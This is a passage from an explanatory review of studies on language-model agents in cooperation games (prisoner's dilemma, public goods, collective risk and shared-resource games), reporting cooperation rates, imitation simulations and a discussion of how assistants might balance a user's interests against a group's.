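| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording without the stated goal changed little, so the change at zero risk came from stating the goal. But even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Under the original prompt, three models could mostly identify which strategy earned more at each level of risk when asked, yet they contributed the same amount at every level. Strong risk aversion could explain the contributions at p = 0.1, but neither risk aversion nor concern for others can explain them at p = 0.

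*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language models in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game with an explicit moral context. It reports that the models often failed to act on that context, particularly when doing so lowered their own payoff.

### The size of the payoffs

Multiplying all the payoffs in a game by ten doesn't change how a rational agent plays. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for language models, using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma at ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original payoffs. They ran 10,000 games between copies of the same model, again without any training. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rate of cooperation across the scales.

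| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales. Other models' cooperation rates shifted in different directions, so averaging across models hides much of the effect. A model's cooperation rate at one scale is therefore a weak predictor of its behavior when more or less money is at stake.

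Instructions about character were also unreliable. Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. Claude and Gemini cooperated more at larger payoff scales if told they were cooperative, but Qwen and Grok did the opposite at every scale.

The study doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the prompt describes a criminal interrogation with penalties, where a "cooperative" suspect could be one who cooperates with the police. The study also didn't test whether the models understood the dilemma, so misunderstanding can't be ruled out here as it can in the moral hazard experiment.

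### Large populations of agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied groups of up to 256 agents. They used either a selfish or a collective prompt to ask Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. The programs played for 20 rounds in a public goods game, a game in which at least half the group must contribute to avoid a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that can run out.

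The researchers then simulated 512 users who could see how much others earned and tended to copy the model and prompt of those who earned more. The table shows how many users ended up with a collective prompt. Welfare is the group's total earnings, scaled from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4: collective prompts | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective prompts | Groups of 64: welfare |
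|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to chance. Some small groups happen to consist entirely of cooperators, who earn a lot and attract imitators. If 40% of users choose a collective prompt, the chance that all the other members of an agent's group have one is 6% in a group of four and practically zero in a group of 64.

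In the public goods game, the multiplier also stays at 2 as the group grows, so the k needed for cooperation rises from 0.33 in a group of 4 to 0.49 in a group of 64. This would have made cooperation harder to sustain in larger groups even without the effect of chance.

The collective prompt doesn't guarantee good results. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies were close to a rule of cooperating only if everyone else had cooperated in the previous round. When 64 agents shared a resource and all used Gemini's collective strategies, the group reached only 50% of the scale.

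A larger population can help cooperation even though a larger group hurts it. Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation in populations of six and 30 agents, with six players in every game. With six agents, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute nothing in the last round. At p = 0.9, the group reached its target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if a model was picked at random. With 30 agents, imitation favoured Gemini, which contributed an equal share, at moderate and high risk.

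Mixed groups can also fail because of one member. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target in these experiments. When Qwen replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because a group that splits the target exactly equally will miss it if one player skips the last payment.

In both studies, the populations changed because simulated users copied one another, not because any model learned from the games. The results therefore show which models and prompts would spread, but not how further training would change the models.

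### The user and the group

There is a good case against an assistant holding back for the sake of a group, because doing so spends its user's money or time on other people. The user chose the assistant to act on their behalf and usually can't check each decision. If it gives something up, they can't easily tell whether it prevented harm or contributed out of habit to a fund that protects nobody, as four models did when the risk was zero. An assistant that always cooperates also negotiates poorly, as the agents trained on the sum did in Trust-and-Split.

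One reason for assistants to consider the group is that every user gets less if every assistant is greedy, as the agents trained on own reward were in Trust-and-Split. Greedy agents can also harm people who never agreed to be involved. Piche and colleagues and Willis and colleagues both mention automated crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and overloaded some of them. And the user's sacrifice can be tiny compared with the benefit to others. Few people would want an assistant to withhold a safety warning to save them 0.05 when the warning was worth 0.60 to someone else.

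Individual and social reward conflict least when the same agents meet repeatedly and can recognise each other. Advantage Alignment shows that an agent can then serve its user by cooperating with those who cooperate, even if it gives no weight to the group's reward. This strategy fails when the partner never sees the agent's effort, and it works poorly in large anonymous groups. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, for example, an agent sees only how many others cooperated, so it can't punish a free-rider without hurting everyone else.

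In such cases, changing the incentives is more promising than relying on the agent's goodwill. In the moral hazard game, a larger share of the benefit was enough to make GPT-5.6 Sol query reliably. Reputations, limits on the use of a shared service and the reward exchange described earlier could have a similar effect, and each lets an assistant keep serving its user's interests.

Letting users decide how heavily their assistants weigh other people's interests respects users' authority, but it brings back the dilemma between the two owners who each choose a k. In five of the six simulations in the table, most users ended up with a selfish prompt. A default that applies to all assistants would avoid this problem, provided users couldn't easily switch it off. Willis and colleagues suggest testing whether prosocial training or default prompts would change the outcome. Such a default would also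 have to persist through later training on the assistant's own reward, which removed the cooperative behavior of the models Piche and colleagues tested.
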